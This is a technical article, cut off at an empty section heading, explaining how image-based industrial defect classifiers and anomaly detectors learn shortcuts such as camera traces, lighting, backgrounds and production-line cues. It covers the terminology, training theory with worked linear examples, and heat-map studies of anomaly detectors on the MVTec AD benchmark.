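# Shortcut learning in image-based industrial inspection: when models read the equipment, the background or the site instead of the product

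## How image-based inspection works and what a shortcut is

Image-based inspection uses cameras and software to judge manufactured parts, materials and production processes. It detects scratches on metal, stains on packaging, faults on circuit boards and pores in 3D-printed metal. Older systems followed rules that an engineer wrote for one product under one lighting setup. Most newer systems use neural networks, which learn to make these judgements from example images.

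An inspection network receives only a grid of pixel values, which depend on the part but also on the holder, the lamp, the camera, the file format and the building. If most of the defective examples came from one camera, the network can get most answers right by recognising that camera. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. A model that relies on this one passes its tests but fails in service when somebody replaces the camera.

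### From the part to the pixels

Vision Systems Design's *Components of a machine vision system* describes a typical system in which a light brings out the contrast of the features of interest, a lens focuses the reflected light onto a sensor, the camera's electronics turn the signal into a digital image, and software decides whether the part is defective. *A Comprehensive Survey for Real-World Industrial Defect Detection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also includes the machinery that positions the part and camera, such as conveyor belts, rails, turntables and robot arms. Every stage can leave traces in the image that are unrelated to the part's quality.

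The holder that keeps a component in place can become a shortcut. For *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025), researchers photographed 46 components from two defective car gearboxes, one from a BMW and one from a Mini. They mounted the components on different 3D-printed axes, lit them with two LED panels and turned them step by step, so that each gear tooth passed through the focus of a 35 mm lens. Even in this careful set-up, a sliver of an axis in the frame would predict damage if damaged teeth happened to be more common on the components that shared that kind of axis. The colour of a tray or a clamp at the edge of the picture could predict damage in the same way.

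Lighting affects the whole frame. *Efficiency-Aware Computational Intelligence for Resource-Constrained Manufacturing Toward Edge-Ready Deployment* (2025), a thesis, describes the usual faults: shadows and bright spots from uneven light, glare, and noise when weak light forces a slower shutter or a higher sensor sensitivity. In one pair of its photographs, the non-conforming part looks considerably brighter than the conforming one. A model could separate those two images by average brightness without using the surface, though one pair is not evidence that the whole dataset differs in this way.

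Lenses differ because of small manufacturing flaws. *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (2021) lists the effects, including radial distortion, which bows straight lines, and chromatic distortion, which separates colours. A mosaic of colour filters sits behind the lens, so each sensor element records only one range of wavelengths, and the camera fills in the missing colours from neighbouring pixels. The survey *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (2020) explains that this step and the later colour correction, enhancement and compression vary with the camera model, and that forensic analysts use the differences as clues.

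Even two cameras of the same model differ. Each pixel of a sensor reads slightly too high or too low, by a factor that stays constant from image to image, and the pattern is unique to the sensor. An analyst can extract it by subtracting a denoised copy from each of several photographs and combining what is left, which mostly cancels the scenes and leaves the fixed pattern. Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) did this in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* with 20 reference images from each of 30 recent phones. The standard matching score separated the phones poorly because phones of one model share part of their pattern. Attribution improved when the researchers subtracted the average score against the other phones of the same model and software version, which suggests that the individual pattern survives a modern phone's heavy image processing. Images from two inspection stations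 can therefore be told apart even if the factory buys identical cameras for both, though this doesn't establish whether an inspection model picks up such a faint pattern. Coarser differences between cameras are easier to document. The European Machine Vision Association's EMVA 1288 standard sets out how to measure a camera's dark noise, gain and quantum efficiency (the share of incoming photons that it registers).

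Software then often shrinks and compresses the image to save bandwidth between camera and server, as BuiDinh, NguyenQuang and colleagues (2026) describe in *End-to-End Joint Training of Super-Resolution and Compression Artifact Removal*. JPEG compression weakens or removes the finest detail. Shrinking merges pixels, and software packages offer several rules for doing so.

These traces persist inside the model. Many inspection systems build on an encoder, a pre-trained network that turns an image into a list of numbers. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained a simple linear classifier to recover how an image was taken and processed from the numbers produced by each of 47 encoders. With the best encoders, which had learned from pairs of images and captions, the classifier identified the level of JPEG compression correctly more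 than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing among the six levels. It also beat chance on camera make, exposure, aperture and focal length, even after the researchers blanked out 95% of each picture to hide its subject. In another test, encoders had to match a phone photograph with a digital camera's photograph of the same scene. When the other pictures in the search collection came from the same type of camera as the query photograph, the success rate could fall from nearly perfect to below 85%. The tests used everyday photographs, not factory images, but inspection models often start from the same encoders.

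One remedy is to use the same imaging set-up for every image. *A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection* (2026) used a single camera fixed above the panel under inspection and one light at one intensity, and discarded four alternative set-ups, so that differences between images would come from the panel. This removes most equipment cues from the data, but it also means the data can't be used to test how a model would behave with another camera.

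### Three kinds of model

A defect classifier learns from labelled images of good and defective items. Some classifiers give one label per image, while others draw a box round each defect or mark its pixels. Cheng and colleagues call this approach closed-set detection because the model recognises only the types of defect in its training data. Factories produce few defective parts, so defective images are scarce, and engineers may have to get more from another line, another year or a laboratory. The labels can then easily become correlated with the equipment used.

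An anomaly detector learns only from good items, scores how far a new image departs from them, and flags the item as defective if the score exceeds a threshold. The standard benchmark, MVTec AD, covers 15 product categories, each with defect-free training images and a test set of good and defective items. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined a very simple detector that compares a new image pixel by pixel with stored good ones. Its score is the squared distance to the nearest one, which a scratch increases, but so does a brighter lamp or a displaced background. The detector trains without defect labels, so it cannot learn to associate defects with a certain camera, and its shortcuts come instead from what its scoring rule counts as a difference.

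Other models estimate a property of the process. *ThermoPore* (2024) predicts the number of pores in metal parts from thermal images recorded during printing, as a laser fuses the powder. Its predictions accounted for 57% of the variation in pore counts (R² = 0.57). In *Instant Particle Size Distribution Measurement Using CNNs Trained on Synthetic Data*, Eljarida, Iraqi and Mekouar (2025) estimate the mix of particle sizes in a material from images instead of using sieves or laser diffraction. They trained on computer-rendered particles, which let them vary lighting and texture freely and break any link between lighting and particle size. Real images can't be controlled in this way. If one printer makes more porous parts than another, a model can use any trace of the printer in the images to help predict porosity.

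### Shortcut, spurious correlation, Clever Hans, confounder

Researchers have used these four terms loosely, often for the same thing. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) distinguishes them. It defines a task as a mapping from input features to a target, and only some of those features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A spurious correlation is a correlation between the target and any other input feature. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. A dataset may therefore contain a spurious correlation between defects and a grey tray without a particular model using the tray as a shortcut. The definition does not depend on the strength of the correlation, so the tray is irrelevant to the task whether it appears with half the defects or all of them.

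Which image features are relevant depends on the inspection task. Brightness, for example, is what a model should measure when grading gloss, but it is a nuisance when detecting cracks.

Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish two sources of the correlations that models use as shortcuts. World-induced correlations exist outside the dataset. In their example, waterbirds spend more time near water, so the background predicts the species. Sampling-induced correlations come from how people gathered the images, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. An inspection team can remove sampling-induced correlations by collecting images differently, but more images of the same kind will not remove world-induced ones. Steinmann and colleagues mention a case from sheet-metal manufacturing, with sensor data instead of images, in which models predicted product quality from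 production speed rather than from the forces on the metal. If speed and quality are correlated in every plant, the correlation will remain however much ordinary production data a team collects.

The Clever Hans effect is correct prediction for the wrong reason. Hans was a horse that seemed to answer questions, but it was reading the questioner's face and failed when it could not see a face. Steinmann and colleagues treat Clever Hans behaviour as equivalent to using a shortcut. For convenience, "shortcut" here means the feature a model relies on, and "Clever Hans effect" means the correct predictions that result.

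A confounder causes two things, which then correlate even though neither causes the other. *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (Kooi, 2022) describes a case with the same structure as many factory ones. One hospital site has only Siemens scanners, another has only Philips, and smoking is more common near the first, so the site influences both how the scans look and which kinds of lung nodule appear in them. Much of the machine-learning literature uses "confounder" to mean the shortcut feature, but Steinmann and colleagues advise keeping the word for its causal sense. The distinction matters because some shortcuts involve no confounder. If an inspector sticks a tag on each part after finding a defect, the tag is a consequence of the defect, and a model that relies on it works only as long as the tagging stays the same.

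Statisticians would draw the line elsewhere, because they call a correlation spurious when it is not causal. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, began with 65 machine-learning papers and found that very few used a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, would not carry over to new data, would not be used by a human, or did harm. A correlation can be spurious by one definition and not by another. Bell and Wang point out that tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon, so the correlation between them is spurious in the statistical sense but stable enough to use for prediction. A factory engineer might likewise defend a cue that has worked for years. That defence holds only while the equipment and the mix of defects stay the same, and the engineer can monitor the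 cue only if they know it exists.

### When a drop in performance is not a shortcut

Distribution shift is any difference between the images a model was trained on and those it processes in use. It can expose a shortcut, but it can also worsen the performance of a model that has none. *ICME 2026 Grand Challenge on Cross-Scenario Defect Detection and Fine-Grained Severity Grading* (2026), which introduces a competition in electronics inspection, warns that models from one production scenario often degrade catastrophically under other cameras or lighting. *Cross-Scenario Industrial Defect Detection via Domain-Robust Training and Metric-Aligned Selection* (2026), which addresses the same challenge, adds that a model that detects defects well may still raise too many false alarms when the appearance of good boards changes. Neither observation shows what the models relied on in the images.

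Experiments by BuiDinh and colleagues on circuit-board images show that a shift can harm a detector's performance without a shortcut being needed to explain it. They shrank the images fourfold, compressed them and ran a fixed defect detector. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding and classifying defects in the right place, was 0.436 at JPEG quality 80 and 0.052 at quality 20. After they trained a restoration network to reduce the detector's errors, the same detector reached 0.965 and 0.669 on the restored images. Much of the information about the defects had evidently survived compression, but in a form the detector could not use.

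Kauffmann and colleagues replaced a crude image-resizing method with a better one that smooths out pixel-level noise, and the share of defective items that their simple anomaly detector passed as good rose from 4% to 26%. The detector had been relying on fine-grained patterns unrelated to the defects, and the better method removed them. In both experiments the score fell, but it took further work to find the cause. Steinmann and colleagues therefore treat a drop in performance on shifted data as a way to find candidate shortcuts.

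### Two production lines and a score of 90%

Five measures recur in the evidence on inspection models:

- Accuracy is the share of all images that the model labels correctly.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, defective items flagged and good items passed; a model that gives every image the same answer scores 50%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are defective) and recall (the share of defective items that the model flags).
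- The area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve is the chance that a random defective item scores higher than a random good one, with ties counting half; guessing gives 0.5.
- The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of defective items that the model passes as good.

Now suppose line A supplies 500 images, 450 of them showing defective products, and line B supplies another 500, 50 of them showing defective products. A model identifies the line, perhaps from the colour of the conveyor belt, and uses nothing else. It classifies every product from A as defective and every product from B as good.

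| | Line A | Line B | Both lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective / good | 450 / 50 | 50 / 450 | 500 / 500 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Miss rate | 0% | 100% | 10% |

When the two lines are pooled, the model scores reasonably well on every measure. Within each line, however, it cannot tell defective products from good ones, and on line B it misses every defect. Its accuracy is still 90% on each line because most products on a line belong to the same class, so checking accuracy line by line does not reveal the problem. If a worn tool raises line B's defect rate from 10% to 50%, the model will pass all the extra defects too.

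A random split cannot expose this shortcut. If 200 of the 1,000 images are set aside at random for testing, the test set will contain about 90 defective and 10 good images from line A, and about 10 defective and 90 good ones from line B. The line predicts the label equally well in both sets, so a model that reads only the line scores about 90%, give or take two points. Repeating the split or collecting ten times as many images in the same proportions only makes that estimate more precise. The test can even rank this model above one that judges the parts themselves and gets 88% right on both lines. Training also favours such cues because they are easy to learn.

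In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a shortcut. They assigned each class of everyday photographs one of 22 JPEG settings and varied how consistently the images in that class received it. As the link between class and setting grew stronger, accuracy rose on test images with the same link and fell on the original test images. A test set split at random from the same data as the training set would have the same link, so it would not reveal the drop.

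Separate scores for each subgroup are more informative than a single average, provided that somebody recorded where each image came from. Kooi shows how an average can hide poor performance on one group. If a model detects 100% of disease cases on one manufacturer's scanner and 50% on another's, it still averages 95% when nine in ten cases come from the first scanner. If nine in ten come from the second, the average is 55%. Another option is a grouped split, which keeps all images from one machine, batch, part or site together in either the training set or the test set, though it needs data from more than two production lines to be informative.

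Features that can serve as shortcuts, like the conveyor belt, fall into five types. All are artefacts, meaning they come from something other than the property being inspected.

| Type of artefact | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A fixed pattern of pixel gains, unique to one sensor | Loison and colleagues |
| Background | Pixels away from the defect that add to an anomaly score | Kauffmann and colleagues |
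| Lighting | A non-conforming part that looks brighter than a conforming one | *Efficiency-Aware Computational Intelligence for Resource-Constrained Manufacturing Toward Edge-Ready Deployment* |
| Markings | A metal token in the corner of chest X-rays, in a slightly different place at each hospital | Bell and Wang |
| Site | A scanner make found at only one of two hospitals with different patients | Kooi |

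## Theory: why training favours the artefact

An artefact is harmless as long as it appears equally often with good and defective items. It becomes a usable cue when the two classes are collected or photographed differently, which happens easily because defective parts are so scarce.

### How a label becomes tied to an artefact

One way to get labelled faults is to cause them. *Data science on industrial data* (Klaeger, Gottschall and Oehm, 2020) describes researchers who provoke a long-lasting fault in a machine and label the resulting data. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025) describes the equivalent for images, which is to collect real objects and damage them by hand in a laboratory. These practices cause a problem only when the defective items are recorded in a separate session, for instance when a team photographs good parts on the line in March and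 damaged ones on a bench in June. The bench, the lamp and the dust on the lens then predict the label as accurately as the damage does.

In *Right on Time*, Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) measured how the speed of a sheet-metal press misled a model, though the model used force curves instead of images. They ran the press in 12 series at 80 to 225 strokes a minute. In some series they changed the hardness of the springs that hold the metal down, so that parts tore. Speed changes the force curve but does not affect the quality of the parts. When the choice of training runs linked speed to defects, a neural network reached a balanced accuracy of only 66% on test runs without that link. When the normal and defective training runs had the same speed, it reached 95%.

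The way images are collected can also tie the label to features unrelated to the defect or material. In a metal-casting case in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023), the defective parts came from a different mould than the good ones, and the classifier used letters on the back of the castings. *Automating Wood Species Detection and Classification in Microscopic Images of Fibrous Materials* (2023) warns that image brightness, or the way one person prepared a sample, can stand in for the type of wood. The researchers therefore used at least three independent preparations of each genus. Baitieva and colleagues note that some datasets of real production defects contain only a few defective objects, photographed from several sides, so any other mark on those objects also predicts the label. An inspector's tag on a rejected part also predicts the label if it is attached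 before the part is photographed.

These ties are all sampling-induced, in the terms of *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. Others exist in the factory itself. Suppose one press wears out and makes most of a month's defective parts. Any trace of that press then predicts defects, in live production as well as in the dataset, until maintenance fits a new tool. Klaeger and colleagues had a model that worked on one month's machine data but failed on another's. They list wear and manual adjustments among the possible causes of such changes, and they consider distinguishing this kind of drift from reliance on a spurious correlation one of the hardest tasks in data science. Engineers can break both kinds of tie with an experiment that varies the fault independently of everything else, but a running factory can't always accommodate one.

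### Several rules fit the same labels

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) established the term "shortcut learning" and grouped under it failures that researchers had given names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. The paper uses "shortcut" for both a decision rule and the feature that rule relies on. Such a rule works on test images from the same distribution as the training images but fails on images from a different one.

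"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could get the right answers in at least three ways, by judging the shape, counting the white pixels (the moons are smaller) or checking the position. It learned to use position, and its accuracy dropped to chance when the positions changed. Nothing in the training images marked shape as the intended rule. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so the outcome depends on the network as well as the data.

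Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the labels. Because the loss depends only on the outputs and the labels, two networks that flag a part with equal confidence have the same loss on it, even if one flags it because of a crack and the other because of the bench.

*A Novel Strategy for Improving Robustness in Computer Vision Manufacturing Defect Detection* (2023) reports what may be an industrial case of shortcut learning. A classifier for defects on mending plates was almost perfect on validation images but failed on a held-out set of plates. A second classifier, trained on defects across many kinds of part, did well on both validation and held-out images. The researchers conclude that the variety forced the model to learn the defect itself. That is plausible, but the two classifiers were tested on different images, so the comparison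 does not establish that variety caused the improvement.

### Simple features come first

When several rules fit the training data, training tends to find a simple one, which is known as simplicity bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 demonstration by Shah and colleagues. Each image joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, yet the trained networks used only the digit, and swapping the photograph did not change their answers. The result was the same with larger networks, regularisation and ensembles of networks.

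Training favours the artefact partly because of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. With two classes, an image's influence on the weights is proportional to the probability the network gives the wrong class, which starts at about 50%. Once an easy cue has reduced that probability to 1%, the image has a fiftieth of its original influence, even if the network has learned nothing about the defect. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have a simple predictor.

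LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a version of this in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Their inputs are long strings of +1s and −1s. The true label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry is informative alone. The third entry represents the artefact and agrees with the label in all but a small share of examples. They trained a two-layer network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on small random batches. The weights on the artefact grow exponentially, so the network soon classifies most examples correctly and confidently, and learning slows while the weights for the true rule are still small. Accuracy then tends to 100% on examples where the artefact agrees with the label and to 0% where it disagrees. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule without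 the artefact.

The proof requires the share of examples in which the artefact and the true rule disagree to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. If the share stays constant, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule too, without forgetting the artefact. A dataset in which every good part comes from the line and every defective part comes from the bench is close to the extreme case, since it contains no counterexamples.

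*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that another simplified network learns the spurious feature faster at first if, roughly, that feature is stronger than the real one even after its strength is discounted for imperfect agreement with the label. Simplicity bias can therefore also help, when the real feature is the stronger one. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, an optimiser that learns features at a more even pace, on handwritten digits with one added pixel as the spurious cue. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

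### A linear case

An artefact doesn't have to be simpler than the defect to cause trouble. It is enough that it is less noisy. Let the label *y* be +1 for a defective part and −1 for a good one, with equal numbers of each, and give a model two ready-made measurements:

- the defect feature, *x*₁ = *y* + noise with standard deviation 1 (say, the contrast of a faint crack);
- the artefact, *x*₂ = *y* + noise with standard deviation 0.5 (say, the brightness of the background).

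The noises are independent and normally distributed. For a measurement *x* whose noise has standard deviation σ, the logarithm of how much likelier *x* is from a defective part than from a good one is

[(*x* + 1)² − (*x* − 1)²] / 2σ² = 2*x*/σ².

This comes to 2*x*₁ for the defect feature and 8*x*₂ for the artefact. The two pieces of evidence are independent, so the best rule adds them and flags a part when 2*x*₁ + 8*x*₂ is positive. Dividing by 2 gives *x*₁ + 4*x*₂, with weights of 1 and 4. Logistic regression, a linear model trained with cross-entropy, converges to this rule given enough data.

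For defective parts, the score *x*₁ + 4*x*₂ averages 5, and its noise has variance 1 + 16 × 0.25 = 5, a standard deviation of 2.24. The average is 2.24 standard deviations above zero, so the rule is right 98.7% of the time. By symmetry, its accuracy is the same for good parts.

The artefact becomes independent of the label if, for example, half the parts in each class are imaged on the line and half at the bench. The average score is then still 5 for half the defective parts, but it is 1 − 4 = −3 for the other half, and the rule catches only 9.0% of those. Overall accuracy falls to 53.9%, barely better than chance, although the defect feature is as informative as before.

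| Rule | Artefact follows the label | Artefact independent of the label | Artefact reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect feature alone | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Artefact alone | 97.7% | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| Both, with weights 1 and 4 | 98.7% | 53.9% | 9.0% |

On a random split, the rule that ignores the artefact scores almost 15 points lower than the combined rule, but it is the only one of the three whose accuracy does not fall when the link between artefact and defect breaks. Even when the artefact is as noisy as the defect feature, the best rule weights the two equally, and its accuracy falls from 92.1% to 71.1% when the link breaks.

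The model gives the artefact weight here because the defect feature is a noisy predictor of the label. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse a linear model in which the artefact adds no information about the label once the defect feature is known. With enough data and no regularisation, the model on average does not rely on the artefact. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights that often lowers test error, makes the model rely on it again. They prove that the penalty with the lowest ordinary test error lies in a range where reliance on the artefact is positive and still increases with the penalty. Tuning a model on a random split can therefore increase its reliance on the artefact even in this more favourable case.

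### Deep networks, large networks and more data

The linear model is given its two features directly, whereas a deep network has to find the crack among thousands of pixels before using it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). In their experiments, linear models stayed fairly close to the statistically best rule. Adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units made models rely too heavily on the more available feature, and further layers increased this reliance. They also trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on images of one coloured circle and one coloured square. It relied too heavily on the object that covered more pixels, even when the other object's colour was the better predictor. A background covers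 far more pixels than a hairline crack, so the linear case probably understates the risk for deep networks.

Larger models can rely more on the artefact. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues simulated 3,000 examples in which the artefact agreed with the label 90% of the time and was much less noisy than the real feature. They gave the other 10% extra weight in training, which should have discouraged reliance on the artefact. The best small model had an error of 28.5% on its worst group of examples, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. A model big enough to fit every training example can use the artefact for the majority and memorise the exceptions. When the artefact agreed with the label in only half the examples, the large models did better than the small ones.

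Whether more data helps depends on which cue predicts the labels better. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. Describing them with a given rule takes *L* + *N* × *D* bits, where *L* is the length of the rule, *N* the number of images and *D* the average number of bits per image needed to make up for the rule's imperfect predictions. A crude shortcut has a small *L* and a large *D*. If the intended rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe but saves half a bit per image, it gives the shorter total description beyond 20,000 images. In tests on coloured handwritten digits, the dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes.

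More training data can also lead a network to rely on the artefact. When Marty and colleagues added small patterns that were hard to learn but highly predictive, the networks relied on the digits at moderate dataset sizes and on the patterns at larger ones. Similarly, a network might ignore a sensor's intricate fixed pixel pattern when trained on a few hundred images but learn it from a million. The theory assumes that each rule uses entirely separate features, whereas real networks blend them. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pre-training makes the intended rule easier to learn. It may do the same for the artefact, since Ramos and colleagues found traces of cameras and compression in pre-trained encoders.

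This theory applies to models that learn from labels. Anomaly detectors have other, structural causes of shortcut learning, and only experiments with planted artefacts can compare the types of network now in use. Theory also cannot establish how often shortcuts occur in factories, because every proof assumes a link between artefact and label. In a real plant, the strength of that link and the noise in the artefact and the defect have to be measured.

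## Explanation studies of anomaly detectors

Even an anomaly detector trained without defect labels can flag defective items because of features unrelated to their defects. Researchers found this by computing a heat map of how much each image region contributed to an item's score and comparing it with the defect's true position.

### Images with outlined defects

Most of this work uses MVTec AD, because its makers marked every defect pixel by pixel. Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues report in *MVTec AD* that the dataset has 5,354 images of ten kinds of object, such as bottles, screws and zippers, and five surfaces, such as wood and leather. Of these, 3,629 are for training and 1,725 for testing (467 good, 1,258 defective). The researchers made 73 types of defect by hand. They took the images with one type of industrial sensor, two lenses and tightly controlled light, though they varied the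 light on purpose for some objects. Because the equipment is so uniform, a detector that responds to the wrong thing is unlikely to be responding to a difference between cameras or sites.

The best detectors now make almost no mistakes on these images. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) reports an area under the ROC curve of 99.9%. The explanation studies tested older, weaker detectors, but their question also applies to the newer ones, because even a near-perfect score does not show which part of the image a detector used.

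### Detection accuracy minus explanation accuracy

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) compared three types of detector:

- Kernel density estimation stores the good training images and gives a new image a high score if it is far from them, with the nearest ones counting most.
- An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. It learns to rebuild good items, and the score is the squared difference between an image and its reconstruction.
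- A deep one-class model converts the image into features, using a network that learned another task, and scores how far those features lie from the features of good items.

The one-class model made some use of labels, because the researchers tuned one of its settings on some defective images. It also performed much better on average than the other two models, with an area under the ROC curve of 88% across the 15 categories, compared with 64% for density estimation and 63% for the autoencoder.

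All three scores are distances, so layer-wise relevance propagation can explain each of them. It works backwards from the score through the model, dividing each unit's share of the score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, until every pixel has a share. If a unit holds 10 points and its two inputs contributed 3 and 2 to its activation, they receive 6 and 4. For a squared distance, a pixel with value *x* and reference value *u* receives (*x* − *u*)².

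Kauffmann and colleagues then defined a Clever Hans score:

Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy

Detection accuracy is the area under the ROC curve. Explanation accuracy is the cosine similarity between the heat map and the true outline, from 0% for no overlap to 100% for a perfect match. The table gives the three highest scores on MVTec AD for each detector, with explanation accuracy calculated by subtraction.

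| Detector | Category | Detection accuracy | Explanation accuracy | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density estimation | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
| Density estimation | Grid | 71.7 | 10.3 | 61.4 |
| Density estimation | Zipper | 61.4 | 7.7 | 53.7 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Autoencoder | Grid | 74.6 | 8.2 | 66.4 |
| Autoencoder | Wood | 88.5 | 23.7 | 64.8 |
| One-class model | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |
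| One-class model | Screw | 86.9 | 11.6 | 75.3 |
| One-class model | Zipper | 92.4 | 17.5 | 74.9 |

Individual heat maps illustrate these numbers. One bottle, photographed from above, had a large patch of contamination in the centre, but the autoencoder's score came from fine details near the rim. On a piece of wood with small holes, most of the density score came from the grain. On a zipper whose teeth had come apart, the one-class model responded mainly to the edge where the fabric meets the white background. All three items correctly received high scores.

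Some entries in the table overstate the problem. A detector that guesses is right 50% of the time, so if its heat map misses the defect completely, it gets a Clever Hans score of 50 even though it isn't reliably right for any reason. Density estimation on zippers is close to this case. Cosine similarity is also a strict measure, since a map that evenly highlights a quarter of the defect and nothing else has a similarity of only 50%. The bottle and toothbrush entries are more persuasive, because detection is at least 95% accurate and the maps match the outlines poorly.

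### Three structural causes

A classifier's shortcuts usually come from correlations in its training data. Kauffmann and colleagues instead trace anomaly detectors' errors to how each type of detector computes its score, which more training images would not change.

For density estimation, they show that the score can reduce to the distance from the mean training image. Let *x* be the new image and *x*₁ to *x*_N the training images. The score is

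*o*(*x*) = −(1/γ) log Σⱼ exp(−γ‖*x* − *x*ⱼ‖²),

where γ sets how strongly the nearest images dominate. In images with many thousands of pixels, the distances to different training images tend to be similar. Let *d̄* be the average squared distance from *x* to the training images. Taking it out of the sum gives

*o*(*x*) = *d̄* − (1/γ) log Σⱼ exp(−γ(‖*x* − *x*ⱼ‖² − *d̄*)).

If the exponents are close to zero, exp(*t*) is approximately 1 + *t*. The deviations from the average cancel out, so the sum is about *N*, and the score is about *d̄* − (log *N*)/γ. The average squared distance can itself be split into two parts:

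*d̄* = ‖*x* − *x̄*‖² + (1/*N*) Σⱼ‖*x*ⱼ − *x̄*‖²,

where *x̄* is the mean of the training images. The second part is the same for every new image, so only the distance from the mean affects the ranking.

This explains the wood example. Averaging 247 pieces of wood blurs out their grain, so every stripe on a new piece counts as a departure from the mean, and the stripes cover far more pixels than a few small holes. The approximation holds only when γ times each deviation is small. With a larger γ, the nearest training images dominate the score, but it still adds up differences over the whole image, including the grain.

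The autoencoder's reconstruction of a defective item may not look like a good item, or like any real item. The difference between the image and the reconstruction then has little to do with the defect. On the bottle, the network reconstructed the contamination better than some of the normal detail near the rim, so the rim contributed most to the score.

The one-class model uses features from a network trained to classify everyday photographs. Such a network amplifies some differences and suppresses others, which helps it recognise an object in many poses and lighting conditions, but the suppressed differences can include defects. The border of the zipper's fabric evidently produced much stronger features than the gap between the teeth.

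Since the three types of detector fail in different ways, Kauffmann and colleagues put the detectors' scores on a common scale and averaged them. The combined detector had a lower Clever Hans score than the one-class model but also detected defects less well. The researchers ranked it first on the two measures together. They expected it to generalise better based on the heat maps, not on a test with changed images.

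Heat maps of defective items alone cannot show whether a detector ranks those items highest because of their defects. Suppose the grain adds about 100 points to the score of every piece of wood and a hole adds 10. On a piece with a hole, 91% of the heat map falls on the grain. If the grain's contribution varies by only a point or two between pieces, the hole still decides which pieces score highest, and the detector is right for the right reason. If it varies by 50 points, the grain decides most cases. Even in the favourable case, the detector has a hidden dependence on the grain, because whoever sets the threshold must place it between 100 and 110.

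### The high-frequency detector

*Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) showed that this kind of dependence can cause failures when the images change. The article's 2024 preprint introduced the detector that compares images pixel by pixel, and the detailed figures come from that preprint.

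The detector is called D2Neighbors. With *u*₁ to *u*_N as the stored good images, its score is a soft minimum of the squared distances:

*o*(*x*) = −(1/γ) log [(1/*N*) Σⱼ exp(−γ‖*x* − *u*ⱼ‖²)].

Apart from a constant, this is the same as the density score from 2020. Kauffmann and colleagues kept the five MVTec AD categories in which it reached an F1 of about 0.9 or more: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. Their results therefore cover a third of the dataset's categories, chosen because this simple detector seemed to work on them.

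Relevance propagation assigned most of the score to the defects but a noticeable part to the background. To find out what the detector was responding to there, the researchers added a layer that converts the image into a sum of striped patterns, from coarse to fine, and then back into pixels. The first conversion is a discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. Because the second conversion reverses the first, the detector's output stays the same, but relevance propagation can now divide the score among patterns as well as pixels.

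For example, if a new image differs from a stored one by 3 in one pixel and 1 in its neighbour, the squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10. This distance can also be divided by pattern. The coarse pattern, in which both pixels change together, contributes (3 + 1)²/2 = 8, and the fine pattern, in which they change in opposite directions, contributes (3 − 1)²/2 = 2.

On the real images, the defects appeared mostly in the middle frequencies. The background contributions came mainly from the high frequencies, meaning the finest patterns. The detector responded to harmless details, including the border of the bottle, the text on the capsules, specks on the pills and individual toothbrush bristles.

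### A change of resizing method

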